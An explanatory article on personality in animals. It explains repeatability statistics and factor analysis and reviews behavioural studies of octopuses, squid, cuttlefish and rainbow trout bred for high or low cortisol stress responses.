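# Personality in octopuses, fish, insects and spiders, and how far the idea of a trait extends

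## What counts as a personality trait in an animal

Biologists use the term "animal personality" for differences in behaviour between individuals of one species that persist over time. Some fish resume feeding seconds after a shadow passes over the tank, while others stay hidden for minutes. If the same fish are quick or slow each time researchers repeat the test, the difference may be a personality trait. Since the 1990s, researchers have reported such differences in octopuses, fish, insects and spiders, and also in sea anemones, which have no brain.

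Locurto (2007), in *Individual Differences and Animal Personality*, traces the empirical study of animal personality back to the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov, who identified personality types in dogs. Biologists still treated differences between individuals mostly as noise around an evolutionary optimum, according to Laskowski, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Individual Behavioral Variation*. That changed in several fields at about the same time. Animal scientists noticed that some individuals try to escape a stressor while others freeze, and behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour serves survival and reproduction, found animals that were consistently more active under threat of predation than theory predicted. A handful of papers in the early 2000s turned the subject into a field, though they used different terms for it, including behavioural types, temperament and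 personality.

### Testing subjects that cannot answer questions

Psychologists measure human personality largely by questionnaire. Animal researchers instead have people rate the animals on traits, or code behaviour directly by counting and timing what each animal does. Gosling (2001), in *From mice to men*, found both methods throughout the literature of the time, judged the ratings generally reliable, and found some evidence of their validity. Research on fish, insects and spiders relies mostly on coding, since few people know individual animals of these kinds well enough to rate them.

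One example of coding is a test of boldness, the readiness to take risks. In *Stability of short-term boldness personality under nutritional and disturbance stress*, Parthasarathy, Friedrich and Schneider (2026) worked with 180 Indian social spiders, each with its own paint mark. They kept a spider alone in a small dish for an hour, moved it to a larger one, waited a minute and then blew a puff of air at it from a syringe. A spider usually responds by drawing its legs under its body and keeping still. The score is the number of seconds until it moves again, so a short wait counts as bold and a long one as shy. Spiders that did not react scored zero, and the researchers stopped timing at 20 minutes. They ran the test on three consecutive days.

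Studying personality in animals requires testing each one repeatedly. A spider that stays huddled for ten minutes in one test may be shy, or it may be reacting to something that happened that morning, and researchers cannot tell which from a single score. With several scores per animal, they can compare the variation between individuals with the variation within each one.

Other common tests measure how an animal moves about an unfamiliar arena, how long it takes to leave a refuge, or how it responds to a new object. The names researchers give these measurements should be treated with some caution. A widely used scheme sorts behaviour into boldness, exploration, activity, aggression and sociability. Its creators offered it as a working tool, but Laskowski and colleagues complain that it has become the default picture of how behaviour varies in all animals. Researchers usually don't know whether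 the time taken to leave a refuge and the distance covered in an open arena reflect one trait or two. For example, Magura, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-specific but not urbanisation-related behavioural differences in a wolf spider, Pardosa alacris*, counted the squares away from the wall that a spider entered in an open box. Earlier researchers had interpreted this measure sometimes as exploration and sometimes as boldness. Laskowski and colleagues recommend naming the measurement itself and interpreting it later.

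### Repeatability

The usual statistic for consistent differences is repeatability, written R. It is the share of all the variation in a behaviour that is due to differences between individuals:

R = among-individual variance / (among-individual variance + within-individual variance)

Variance is the average squared distance from a mean. The among-individual variance measures how far apart the animals' averages are, and the within-individual variance measures how much a typical animal's scores scatter around its own average from test to test. R is 0 if every animal has the same average, and 1 if the animals differ and each one scores the same every time.

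Suppose that in one population of fish the among-individual variance is 4 and the within-individual variance is 6. Repeatability is then R = 4 / (4 + 6) = 0.4. In a second population the fish are more alike, with an among-individual variance of 1, but each fish fluctuates as much as in the first. Now R = 1 / (1 + 6), or about 0.14. Repeatability is almost two thirds lower, although the individual fish are no less consistent. Repeatability can also stay the same when the variances differ. Variances of 8 and 12 give 0.4 again, although both are twice as large as in the first population. For this reason, Laskowski and colleagues encourage researchers to publish the two variances alongside the ratio.

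R is also the expected correlation between two scores from the same individual, which is why statisticians call it the intraclass correlation. If R is 0.4 and a fish takes 10 seconds longer than average on one test, the best guess is that it will take about 4 seconds longer than average on the next.

R therefore describes a population under particular test conditions, not any one animal. A population can have a respectable R even if some individuals are steady and others erratic. R also depends heavily on the test. Magura and colleagues put 253 wolf spiders through two tests and repeated both after 24 hours. A combined score for movement in an open box had a modest R of 0.219, while a combined score for how long and how far a spider ran after a tap on the back had an R of 0.026, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The open-box R was higher in city spiders (0.286) than in forest spiders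 (0.141), but the margins of error overlap so widely that the difference may be due to chance.

R also does not show why animals differ, as Wilson (2018) argues in *How should we interpret estimates of individual repeatability?* If animals seldom move far and their landscape has rich and poor patches, those in rich patches will differ from those in poor patches every time researchers test them. R will then be high whether or not the animals would still differ if they all lived in one place. Some biologists call this pseudo-repeatability and want it removed. Wilson instead thinks R has two legitimate values, one for the real landscape and one for a hypothetical uniform landscape, and that researchers must state which they mean.

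A poor correction for body size can also produce a misleading R. Wilson simulated 1,000 data sets in which body mass was the only thing about an individual that affected the trait. Dividing the trait by mass, a common way to correct for size, gave a typical R of about 0.40, statistically significant in every data set. When Wilson instead included mass as a separate term in the statistical model, R fell to 0.007. A reader who saw only the first figure would wrongly conclude that the animals differed in some way beyond their size.

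### Time, context and rank order

Consistency over time and consistency across contexts are separate matters. A context is the kind of situation in which the test takes place, such as feeding, threat or novelty. A spider that recovers quickly from an air puff on three days running is consistent over time. Whether it is also quick to approach prey or enter a strange box is a question about contexts, and no number of air puffs will settle it. Kaiser and Müller, in a philosophical analysis of biologists' practice, list three criteria for a personality trait: the individual behaves differently from others, the difference is stable for a certain time, and it holds in different contexts. Many biologists ask for less. As Wilson reports, the usual definition requires behaviour to be repeatable across time "and/or" context, so a study of one behaviour in one test can qualify. (Whether it should is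 a matter of dispute.)

The two kinds of consistency are easy to confuse, as the air-puff experiment shows. Parthasarathy and colleagues fed half of their colonies and starved the other half, and within each colony they prodded half of the spiders with a paintbrush before testing. Repeatability was between 0.30 and 0.40 in all four combinations, and the researchers conclude that boldness is robust to short-term changes in hunger and disturbance. However, they compared different spiders under different treatments. Their result is good evidence that hungry spiders differ among themselves about as consistently as fed ones do. Researchers would have to test the same spiders in both conditions to learn whether the boldest when fed are still the boldest when starved.

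Researchers in this field look for rank-order consistency, in which animals keep their order from boldest to shyest even if all of them shift. Nakagawa and colleagues describe this as "relative, not absolute, consistency". The spiders took somewhat longer to move again with each successive trial, so the group grew shyer, but individual differences persisted.

If three fish take 10, 20 and 30 seconds to emerge from a shelter on Monday, and each takes ten seconds longer on Tuesday, their order and the gaps between them stay the same. But the formula above gives an R of only 0.6 for the raw scores, because it counts each fish's change as within-individual variance. If the researcher first subtracts the general slowing from Monday to Tuesday, R becomes 1, which is also correct.

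A behavioural syndrome is a correlation across individuals between different behaviours, or between behaviour in different contexts. For example, the most aggressive individuals in a population may also tend to be the most active. Testing for a syndrome takes repeated measurements of both behaviours in each animal. Without them, it is easy to confuse a syndrome with a correlation within individuals, such as each fish being more active at the moments when it is more aggressive. Laskowski and colleagues note that the two correlations can run in opposite directions.

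### Several kinds of repeatability

As the toy case shows, researchers have to decide which sources of variation to include in the formula. Nakagawa, Westneat and colleagues (2026) distinguish the options in *Understanding different types of repeatability and intra-class correlation* and conclude that no single version suits every purpose.

They call the formula above, which has only two variances, ordinary repeatability. Adjusted repeatability leaves out variation that the researchers regard as an artefact of the study, such as a difference between two observers or two laboratories. Unadjusted repeatability keeps a further source of variation in the denominator because it is part of the animals' lives, as temperature is for a fish in a pond. Leaving out real biological variation makes individuals look more distinctive than they are in nature. Nakagawa and colleagues warn that this often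 happens by accident, because standard software omits the variance due to such factors unless the researcher adds it back. Researchers can reasonably disagree about how to treat sex. If males are bolder than females, one researcher might count that as part of how individuals differ, while another might remove it to compare males with males and females with females.

Repeatability is harder to interpret when individuals respond differently to the same change. If all fish become more active in warmer water, but some much more than others, individual differences widen as the water warms. For example, if the within-individual variance is 6 at every temperature and the among-individual variance is 1 at 10°C, 4 at 20°C and 9 at 30°C, repeatability is about 0.14, 0.4 and 0.6 respectively. These are conditional repeatabilities, each valid at one temperature. A marginalized repeatability uses the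 average among-individual variance over the whole range, and is about 0.44 here if the three temperatures are equally common. A repeatability measured only in warm water may therefore be accurate for that temperature but a poor guide to the species.

### How repeatable behaviour is on average

*The repeatability of behaviour* (2009), a meta-analysis by Bell, Hankison and Laskowski, is the field's standard reference point. It pools 759 estimates of R from 114 earlier studies of 98 species, excluding domesticated and zoo animals. The average was 0.37, so in a typical study differences between individuals account for a bit over a third of the variation in behaviour. The rest comes from changes in the animal, changes in its surroundings and measurement error.

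The average combines 759 estimates for different kinds of behaviour, 475 of them for courtship and mate preference, so it is only a loose guide to the repeatability of boldness or aggression. Aggression, mating behaviour and habitat choice were among the most repeatable kinds of behaviour, while activity, migration and mate preference were among the least. Behaviour was more repeatable in the field than in the laboratory, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. Invertebrates, which supplied 266 of the estimates, did not differ clearly from vertebrates overall, and there was little support for the popular notion that simpler animals behave more rigidly.

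Bell and colleagues found higher repeatability when tests were less than a year apart than when they were further apart, but only after they excluded two studies that were far larger than the rest. These were a study of courtship in 972 fruit flies, with low repeatability over a short interval, and a study of habitat choice in 1,318 kestrels, with high repeatability across years. We would expect higher repeatability over short intervals, because an animal tested twice in a week is likely to be about the same size, in the same condition and in the same surroundings both times, and any of these can keep its behaviour steady for a while. Nakagawa and colleagues therefore regard short-term values as a misleading guide to consistency over a lifetime. This caution applies to the two spider experiments described above, which lasted three days and one day.

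The published average repeatability may also be somewhat too high. Many of the original researchers measured repeatability as a first step towards studying a behaviour's genetics, so they probably tended to pick behaviours they already suspected were heritable.

### From octopus brains to no neurons at all

The formula for R doesn't involve the brain, so researchers can calculate it for any organism they can test twice. Some of the animals they have tested are much more closely related to humans than others. Fish, the closest, are vertebrates whose brains have the same main divisions as ours but a much smaller forebrain. Octopuses have about half a billion neurons, about as many as some mammals, but most of these are in their arms. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was probably a small worm-like animal that lived well over 500 million years ago.

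Insects and spiders belong to yet another branch. A honeybee's brain has about a million neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. A spider's central nervous system is a compact mass around the gullet, in the front part of the body. Sea anemones have no brain, but they have neurons that form a net throughout the body. The idea of a trait has been extended as far as bacteria, which are single cells and have no neurons.

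## Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish

Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish are cephalopods, a group of molluscs with large brains and mostly short lives. People who look after octopuses tend to find them very different from one another. *Interview with an Octopus* (Krakauer, 2012) reports that staff at the Seattle Aquarium gave individual names only to seals, sea otters and octopuses. An octopus named Emily Dickinson hid in a three-inch gap behind the backdrop of her tank, while another, Ursula, squirted water at the staff and tore her tank apart.

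Roland Anderson, a biologist at the aquarium, wanted to know whether such differences would still appear when measured. Most of the stories were about giant Pacific octopuses, but aquariums keep too few of them for a study. He and the psychologist Jennifer Mather instead tested 44 red octopuses (*Octopus rubescens*), which have an arm span of about a foot.

Mather and Anderson (1993), in *Personalities of Octopuses (Octopus rubescens)*, tested octopuses in three situations common in captivity. In the "alerting" test, Anderson opened the tank lid and put his head close to the opening. In the "threat" test he touched the animal with a test-tube brush, and in the "feeding" test he dropped a live shore crab into the water. The researchers scored 19 behaviours. For catching the crab, an octopus scored 2 if it leapt at the crab using its water jet, 1 if it walked over, and 0 if it waited until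 the crab came within reach, according to the scale quoted in *Ivory Towers*, a column in the newspaper The Independent.

A factor analysis of the scores gave three dimensions, which Mather and Anderson named activity, reactivity and avoidance. Together these accounted for 45% of the variance. The researchers thought the dimensions resembled those of human personality, and suggested that such variation may have something in common across very distantly related animals.

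### What a factor analysis shows

Factor analysis summarises many measurements with a few. The analyst starts with the correlation between each pair of behaviours, which makes 171 correlations for nineteen behaviours. If the octopuses that leap at crabs also tend to grab the brush, a single score can stand in for both behaviours. The analyst then looks for a small number of such scores, each a weighted sum of the original behaviours, that reproduce as much of the pattern of correlations as possible. Many of the later cephalopod studies used principal components analysis, which works in much the same way.

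The correlation between a behaviour and one of the new scores is the behaviour's loading. An experiment on gloomy octopuses, described below, has only five measurements and so makes a convenient example. On the first component, distance moved had a loading of 0.90, time taken to approach −0.87, number of touches 0.75, change in skin brightness 0.48, and change in skin pattern −0.11. An octopus with a high score therefore moved a lot, approached quickly and touched often. The component's share of the variance is the average of the squared loadings:

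(0.80 + 0.75 + 0.57 + 0.23 + 0.01) / 5 ≈ 0.47

That single score thus accounts for about 47% of the variance in the five measurements. In the 1993 study, three scores accounted for 45% of the variance in 19 behaviours, so more than half of the variation was specific to single behaviours or noise. Even if the behaviours had been unrelated, three scores would have accounted for 3/19 of the variance, or 16%, in a very large sample, and more in a sample of 44, where some behaviours correlate by chance. The 45% is therefore weaker evidence of a pattern than it may seem.

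Mather and Anderson's dimensions are "orthogonal", meaning uncorrelated with one another, because the analyst chose a method that makes them so. An octopus's activity may therefore still be related to its avoidance.

Researchers choose a name for each dimension by looking at which behaviours load on it. The Independent reported the same three dimensions as activity, emotionality and sociability, terms that psychologists use for human temperament. "Sociability" is an odd label for an animal that avoids its own kind. Krakauer gives another example of how easily people misread these animals. Squid and octopuses that turn bright red when fishermen haul them on deck are probably trying to hide, because red is hard to see in deep water, but to people the colour looks like a threat.

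A factor analysis shows which behaviours go together, but it does not show whether individual differences last. Researchers can run one on animals they have tested only once, and the most active octopus in that test might be the least active a week later.

The biologist Roger Hanlon, who has raised more than 20 species of octopus, told Krakauer that Mather and Anderson had concluded too much from observing a small number of animals. He would have preferred an experiment, and he disliked the word "personality" because it raises expectations that the data cannot meet. His preference for experiments is only partly relevant, because repeated tests can show whether animals differ without any experimental manipulation.

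### Young octopuses, dumpling squid and cuttlefish

David Sinn, a biologist who often writes "behavioural syndrome" to avoid the associations of "personality", studied how the differences develop. In 2001 he and his colleagues reported on 73 young *Octopus bimaculoides*, a species that lives for about a year. They kept each animal alone in a small, bare chamber and followed it through its first nine weeks. They analysed 15 behaviours and found four components: active engagement, arousal or readiness, aggression, and avoidance or disinterest.

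In her 2008 review *To boldly go where no mollusc has gone before*, Mather reports that octopuses from the same brood developed similarly, and she takes this as a sign that temperament is partly inherited. This is reasonable evidence, but broodmates are also cared for by the same mother while in the egg and hatch at about the same time, and either could make them alike.

All the young octopuses changed as they grew, whatever their brood. On the website The Cephalopod Page, Sinn describes major changes between the third and sixth weeks, when the octopuses became less engaged with their surroundings and less aggressive. These are changes in the average, so they don't show whether individuals kept their rank order.

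Sinn and Moltschaniwskyj (2005) studied the dumpling squid (*Euprymna tasmanica*), a small, solitary species that lives for five to eight months and buries itself in sand to escape predators. They again found four traits: boldness, activity, reactivity and persistence in burying. However, the traits did not carry over from one situation to another. A squid that was unusually active when threatened was not especially likely to be active when feeding, so a test in only one of these situations would not have measured its activity in general.

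Behaviour under threat and behaviour around food differed in other ways too. Only the threat traits were repeatable in the 2005 experiment, and Sinn and his colleagues later found that behaviour towards predators was heritable but feeding behaviour was not. Females' boldness around food did, however, explain a small part of the differences in how well their eggs hatched. Once fully sexually mature, squid were bolder and more active under threat, and less reactive when feeding. Mather suggests that this reflects a switch from growth to reproduction in an animal that breeds during only one period of its life.

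The dumpling squid also provides the best evidence on how long cephalopod traits last, because Sinn's team followed individuals through their whole lives. The squid were consistent up to nine weeks of age and again after 16 weeks. Between nine and 12 weeks, as they matured, some types of squid stayed much more consistent than others. So a squid's character can be stable within both the juvenile and adult stages even if its juvenile character doesn't reliably predict its adult one.

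Carere, Grignani and colleagues (2015), in *Consistent individual differences in the behavioural responsiveness of adult male cuttlefish*, adapted the three tests from 1993 for cuttlefish. The team, which included Mather, lifted the cover of the tank, touched the cuttlefish with a stick and gave it live prey. Three components accounted for 39.6%, 15.6% and 10.3% of the variance, or 65.5% in all. Comparing this total with the smaller share in the red octopuses means little, because the share depends on how many behaviours the researchers score and how closely those behaviours overlap.

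Individual cuttlefish differed consistently across all three tests in how much they floated, stayed on the bottom and moved their fins. General movement and changes in body pattern depended more on the situation. As in the dumpling squid, some differences were general and others appeared only in particular circumstances. But floating and resting on the bottom may also reflect how well a wild animal has settled into a tank, so this consistency is weaker evidence of personality than it would be in cuttlefish raised in captivity.

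### Episodic personality in the gloomy octopus

In 2010 a team led from Macquarie University published the strongest evidence against lasting personality in an octopus. They caught 31 gloomy octopuses (*Octopus tetricus*) by hand in Sydney Harbour and tested each one at one, five and nine days after capture. They used the strict definition of a personality trait, which requires consistency both over time and across contexts.

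The team placed each octopus in a glass aquarium with a flat screen against one end. On each test day it saw four three-minute videos in random order. They showed a crab (feeding), another octopus (threat), a moving jar (novelty) and only a tank of water (a neutral baseline). Each video had three versions, so that an octopus never saw the same crab twice. The researchers measured how soon the octopus approached, how far it moved, how often it touched the screen end of the tank, and how its skin changed in brightness, pattern and texture.

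The octopuses reacted to what the videos showed. They rushed at the crab, often by jet propulsion, and touched the screen repeatedly. When the other octopus appeared, most kept away, and some cowered at the far end or hid in a flowerpot. The inconsistency the team later found was therefore not due to the animals ignoring the screen.

The researchers reduced the five measurements to two components, one for movement and approach and one mostly for skin pattern and texture. They then calculated the repeatability of the octopuses' responses across the three videos on a single day, and across the three days for the same kind of video.

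| Comparison | Movement and approach | Skin pattern and texture |
|---|---|---|
| Across videos, day 1 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Across videos, day 2 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Across videos, day 3 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Across days, crab | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Across days, jar | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Across days, other octopus | 0.00 | 0.07 |

On any one day, an octopus that was quick to attack the crab also tended to approach the jar and the filmed octopus. But an octopus that was bold on the first day was just as likely to be shy on the next test day. One animal approached the filmed octopus at once on the first day, touched it repeatedly and flashed dark colours, but on the second day it stayed motionless behind the pot. The researchers called this "episodic personality", meaning behaviour that is consistent across situations but not over time, which is closer to what most people would call a mood.

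They offered two kinds of explanation. A hormone might affect several behaviours at once and then wear off, so an octopus's responses would be related within a day but not from one day to the next. Flexibility might also benefit an octopus because its surroundings change. But flexibility has drawbacks too, so an octopus might behave consistently while conditions are steady and change its behaviour when they change.

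To check whether the sample was too small, the team calculated that 24 animals would be enough to detect a correlation of 0.7. But a correlation of 0.7 between test days would be exceptionally strong, and the average repeatability in studies of animal behaviour is only 0.37. The results better show that the sample was large enough to rule out consistency of the usual strength, though not a weak tendency. With 31 animals and three tests, a repeatability near zero has a margin of error of roughly 0.2, so even where the estimate across days was highest, at 0.07, the true value is very unlikely to be 0.37. Of the 18 correlations between pairs of days, 12 were slightly negative and none was above 0.23.

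Another possible explanation is that an octopus is bolder on days when it is hungry. The team thought this unlikely because they had subtracted each animal's behaviour during the neutral video from its behaviour during the other three. The subtraction removes any effect of hunger on general restlessness but not on interest in crabs, because a hungry octopus might sit still in front of an empty tank and then rush at food. The feeding schedule is a stronger argument against hunger. The octopuses ate every second evening and the tests were four days apart, so each animal should have been at about the same point in the feeding cycle on the second and third test days.

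The subtraction also affects the central finding, because it creates correlations between the videos. Suppose an octopus's movement during the four videos amounted to four unrelated random numbers, each with variance *v*. Subtracting the neutral score from the other three gives differences with variance 2*v*. Any two differences have a covariance of *v* because they share the neutral score, so their correlation is *v* / 2*v* = 0.5, even though the octopus has shown no consistency. The correlations across videos in the experiment ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. The artefact was probably smaller than 0.5, because octopuses watching an empty tank are likely to vary less than octopuses watching a crab. It could still account for a good part of the consistency within each day.

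Subtracting the neutral score may also have hidden some consistency over time. If one octopus always moves more than another, whatever is on the screen, the subtraction removes that difference. The low figures across days therefore concern how strongly each octopus responded to a crab, a jar or a rival, beyond its usual activity. They are good evidence against lasting boldness in this species. The uncorrected scores could show whether some gloomy octopuses are generally more active than others.

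Recent capture is a less likely explanation. The first test took place only a day after capture, and the octopuses may have settled in at different speeds, which would change their order. But their order on the second test day did not match their order on the third either.

### Two accounts of the 1993 results

The Sydney team wrote that the dimensions Mather and Anderson found in red octopuses were also not consistent over the two weeks of testing. But Mather's review, published two years earlier, describes individuals' positions on the three dimensions as "stable across time". The disagreement matters because the 1993 study is usually cited for the claim that octopuses have personalities.

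The abstract of the 1993 paper supports neither account. Mather and Anderson report that the octopuses differed greatly, that three dimensions accounted for 45% of the variance, and that these resembled human dimensions. They do not mention stability over time, which they would probably have included if it had been a main result. Anderson's later description to Krakauer is also about consistency across situations. He said that an octopus that approached his head boldly would also grab the brush and pounce on the crab.

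Mather helped to run the experiment, so her account should carry some weight, but her review is unreliable on details. It gives the number of young octopuses in Sinn's 2001 study as 37 instead of 73, and names a different species, *Octopus bimaculatus*. Neither she nor the Sydney team gives a repeatability or a correlation between test days for the red octopuses. It is safest to treat the 1993 study as evidence that octopus behaviours form recognisable groups, but not as evidence for or against lasting differences.

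### The puzzle-box study

More recently, Dissegna, Borrelli and colleagues (2023) analysed older data on 54 common octopuses (*Octopus vulgaris*) in *Octopus vulgaris Exhibits Interindividual Differences in Behavioural and Problem-Solving Performance*. Fishermen had caught the animals in the Bay of Naples between 2002 and 2004, and each had gone through 12 days of tests at the marine research station in Naples.

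For the first several days, the experimenters presented a crab and timed the attack. They then tested the octopus's fear of new things by offering a crab alone and a crab next to an unfamiliar metal object. The score was the difference between the two attack times divided by their sum:

(time with object − time without) / (time with object + time without)

A score of 0 means the object made no difference, and a score close to 1 means it greatly delayed the attack. If an octopus took 10 seconds to attack the crab alone and 30 seconds with the object present, the score was 20 / 40 = 0.5. The octopuses also watched a trained neighbour open a black box, chose between a red and a white ball, and learned to avoid the preferred ball when it came with a mild electric shock.

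On day 11 each octopus received a transparent box with a live crab inside, which it could reach by pulling out one plug, unscrewing another or opening a shutter. Octopuses more strongly attracted to new things approached the box sooner and were more likely to open it, but they did not solve it any earlier than the others. Dissegna and colleagues suggest that a strong attraction to novelty may hinder some stages of problem solving. Octopuses that solved the box quickly also tended to do well in the learning task with the shock.

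These results bear on episodic personality, although the researchers did not set out to test it. The scores for attraction to novelty, which came from tests on other days, helped to predict what an octopus did with the box on day 11. That should not have happened if each octopus took on a new character every day, so common octopuses seem to differ in ways that last at least from one day to another.

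The link may also have arisen because the animals came from different places and seasons, both of which were related to how they behaved. An octopus caught in a cold month might be slow in every test for 12 days, which would be pseudo-repeatability. The protocol also excluded octopuses that were still not attacking crabs readily after five days in captivity, so the most timid or distressed animals may be missing from the data.

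### How much a few days can show

Suppose a researcher tests 21 common octopuses on four consecutive days and finds a typical repeatability of 0.37, with a plausible range of about 0.13 to 0.61. The researcher could be fairly confident that differences between the octopuses lasted throughout the tests, but would not know whether those differences were slight or large.

An injury, a change in the weather or the stress of capture can easily affect an octopus's behaviour for four days. In the Naples experiments the researchers allowed five days just for the octopuses to get used to their tanks, so a four-day study that began on arrival would have ended before that period was over. Four days are about 1% of the life of an octopus that lives for a year, equivalent to around ten months of an 80-year human life, which would be a reasonable interval for a study of human personality. But this comparison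 does not show that four days are long enough, because many temporary influences last as long in a short-lived animal as in a long-lived one.

Longer intervals between tests also cause problems, because octopuses change quickly. Krakauer reports that giant Pacific octopuses arrive at the Monterey Bay Aquarium weighing about five pounds and reach 65 pounds or more within six months, doubling in weight about every seven weeks. An animal that was small and vulnerable in the first test may be large and have fewer enemies by the second. After mating, males stop eating and wander without avoiding danger, and females stop eating while they guard their eggs, so there is little reason to expect an octopus's boldness to stay the same.

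A better design would test the same octopuses in several short series, for example four days in one month and four days in the next. If individuals kept their rank order within each series but not between them, the differences would be real but temporary. If they kept it across all the series, even as they grew, the case for personality would be much stronger. The work that followed dumpling squid through their lives is the closest cephalopod research has come to this.

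In the editorial *Why (and How) Personalities in Invertebrates?*, Mather (2012) listed as an open question whether personality differences in invertebrates last from one stage of life to another. Sinn had collected data that could help answer this question for octopuses. He tested young octopuses throughout their first five months, almost half of the species' typical lifespan, but his master's thesis analysed only the data from the first nine weeks.

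## Trout bred for strong and weak stress responses

In the late 1990s, Tom Pottinger and Toby Carrick, at a freshwater laboratory on Windermere in the English Lake District, bred one line of rainbow trout with a strong hormonal response to stress and another with a weak one. The octopus researchers had started by recording behaviour and looking for patterns in it, but Pottinger and Carrick did not choose any fish for its behaviour. The two lines still behaved differently.

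### Coping styles

Biologists usually interpret these trout with a theory from research on mammals and birds. *Coping styles in animals* (Koolhaas, Korte and colleagues, 1999) describes two ways of dealing with a threat, proactive and reactive. A proactive animal fights or flees, and a proactive rodent may bury the source of the danger. A reactive animal keeps still and waits, and tends to be less aggressive. Proactive animals settle into routines easily, while reactive ones are supposed to adjust more readily when circumstances change.

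The two styles also differ in hormones. In a proactive animal, the sympathetic nervous system reacts strongly and large amounts of adrenaline and noradrenaline enter the blood within seconds, but the slower stress hormone cortisol rises only a little. A reactive animal has a weak sympathetic response and a large rise in cortisol. Rats, mice and birds mainly produce corticosterone, a close relative of cortisol.

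Saying that fish have stress coping styles is a stronger claim than saying they have a behavioural syndrome, because it ties behaviour to physiology. The claim can be false even if every animal is perfectly consistent. Some fish might always be bold, and some might always have high cortisol, without bold fish tending to have low cortisol.

An early hint that the theory might apply to fish came from trout short of oxygen. The trout that struggled to escape released more adrenaline and noradrenaline, while those that stayed calm had a larger rise in cortisol, as Schjolden, Backström and colleagues (2005) recount in *Divergence in behavioural responses to stress in two strains of rainbow trout*.

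### From the brain to cortisol

When a fish detects a threat, its hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, releases corticotropin-releasing factor. This causes the pituitary gland to release another hormone, ACTH, into the blood. ACTH then stimulates the interrenal tissue in the front part of the kidney to produce cortisol. This tissue has the same role as a mammal's adrenal glands.

Cortisol helps an animal draw on its energy reserves in an emergency. Prolonged high levels, however, harm growth, reproduction and resistance to disease, according to Øverli, Winberg and Pottinger (2005), in *Behavioral and neuroendocrine correlates of selection for stress responsiveness in rainbow trout*. Farmed fish are often stressed, so the European Commission helped pay for research into whether breeders could produce trout with a weaker stress response.

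### Breeding the two lines

Selection could work only if the strength of the response was a lasting feature of each fish. Pottinger, Pickering and Hurley (1992), in *Consistency in the stress response of individuals of two strains*, had tested 240 marked trout from each of two strains every month for five months and found that some had consistently high or low cortisol. *Repeatability of cortisol stress response in the European sea bass* (2016) reports a repeatability of 0.389, which is close to the average for animal behaviour.

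Pottinger and Carrick (1999), in *Modification of the plasma cortisol response to stress in rainbow trout*, started with 250 two-year-old trout. Once a month for five months, they put the fish into 50-litre tanks, six or seven at a time, and took blood from each one after three hours to measure its cortisol. They averaged the five results for each fish and picked the four highest and four lowest from every holding tank. A fungal disease killed 80% of the males partway through, so they bought fish of a different strain and took all their breeding males from these. The selected females averaged 116 nanograms of cortisol per millilitre of blood plasma in the high group and 56 in the low group. The males differed less, averaging 69 and 45.

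Pottinger and Carrick then mated high with high and low with low, and raised 15 high-cortisol families, 14 low-cortisol families and six from randomly chosen parents. At five months the fish were too small to give enough blood, so the researchers measured stress hormones in the whole body. The low line had more, but they suspect that hormone in tissues other than blood distorted this result. The high line had more cortisol in all five blood tests over the following year.

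In one of these tests the averages were 178 nanograms for the high line, 126 for unselected fish and 81 for the low line. But these figures exaggerate the effect of breeding, because they cover only the six most extreme families from each line, which the researchers had picked partly by their results in that same test. Across all the families, the low line's average was only about 25% below the high line's. Before confinement the lines were almost identical, at about 8 nanograms, so breeding had changed the response to stress and not the resting level.

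The difference seems to arise late in the hormonal chain, since the two lines have similar levels of ACTH during stress. The brain may also contribute. According to *Central corticotropin releasing factor and social stress* (2013), high-cortisol trout confined for three hours had more of the messenger RNA from which cells make corticotropin-releasing factor.

Pottinger and Carrick estimated the heritability of the cortisol response at 0.41. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that is due to the average effects of genes. To estimate it from families, researchers usually plot the offspring's average against their parents' average and take the slope of the best-fitting line. If parents who are 10 units above average have offspring who are 4 units above average, the heritability is 0.4.

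However, the figure of 0.41 is r², the share of the variation between families that the parents' scores account for, and choosing extreme parents inflates it. The slope was 0.90, but it is not reliable here either, because the offspring generally had higher cortisol than their parents, which stretches the scale on one side of the plot. For the next generation, the researchers did use the slope, 0.56, and reported a heritability of 0.6.

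In *Selection response of cortisol and lysozyme in rainbow trout*, Fevolden, Røed and Fjalestad report a realised heritability of 0.50 from a separate breeding programme, which means that the offspring differed from the average by half as much as their selected parents had. This is a reasonable estimate for rainbow trout under these conditions.

### Fights, feeding and memory

Pottinger and Carrick noticed that the two lines grew equally well in separate tanks, but the low-cortisol fish grew larger when the lines shared a tank. They suspected that the low-cortisol fish were winning the competition for food, and tested this with young second-generation fish in *Stress responsiveness affects dominant-subordinate relationships in rainbow trout* (2001).

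Researchers put two trout of matched length, one from each line, into an aquarium with a partition between them, and removed the partition on the fifth day. Three hours later, two observers who did not know which line each fish came from scored each pair. The dominant fish typically patrolled the middle of the tank, chased its rival and took the food, while the other lay still on the bottom. The low-cortisol fish was dominant in 43 of the 46 pairs with a clear winner. If the lines had been equally good at fighting, it would have won about 23.

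The lines also differed in how soon they fed in a new place. In *Differences in behaviour between rainbow trout selected for high- and low-stress responsiveness*, Øverli, Pottinger and colleagues (2002) moved 18 adult females from each line into individual tanks. Within about a week, 40% of the low-cortisol fish had taken food, but none of the high-cortisol fish. Researchers have since used this test to measure boldness in trout. But the young fish in the fighting experiment showed the opposite tendency. Twelve low-cortisol fish refused all food during the days behind the partition, compared with five high-cortisol fish, and all twelve later won their fights.

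Moreira, Pulman and Pottinger (2004), in *Extinction of a conditioned response in rainbow trout*, compared how long the lines retained a learned response. Every day for 18 days, they turned off the water supply to the tanks for five minutes and then drained them, leaving the fish in air for a minute and in shallow water for about 25 minutes. About 70% of the fish learned to react to the interruption alone with a rise in cortisol. The researchers then stopped draining the tanks and tested different fish from them each week.

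Both lines still reacted after one week. After two weeks, fish from the low-cortisol line had clearly higher cortisol than untrained fish of the same line, but fish from the high-cortisol line did not. By the third week, some fish from the low-cortisol line still counted as stressed, but none from the high-cortisol line did.

The count of stressed fish may be biased because the researchers set a separate threshold for each line. A high-cortisol fish probably needed a larger rise to count as stressed, so a fading memory would have been easier to detect in the low line. The averages at two weeks are better evidence because they do not depend on the threshold, but they do not show whether the low-cortisol fish remembered the signal for longer or had learned it better.

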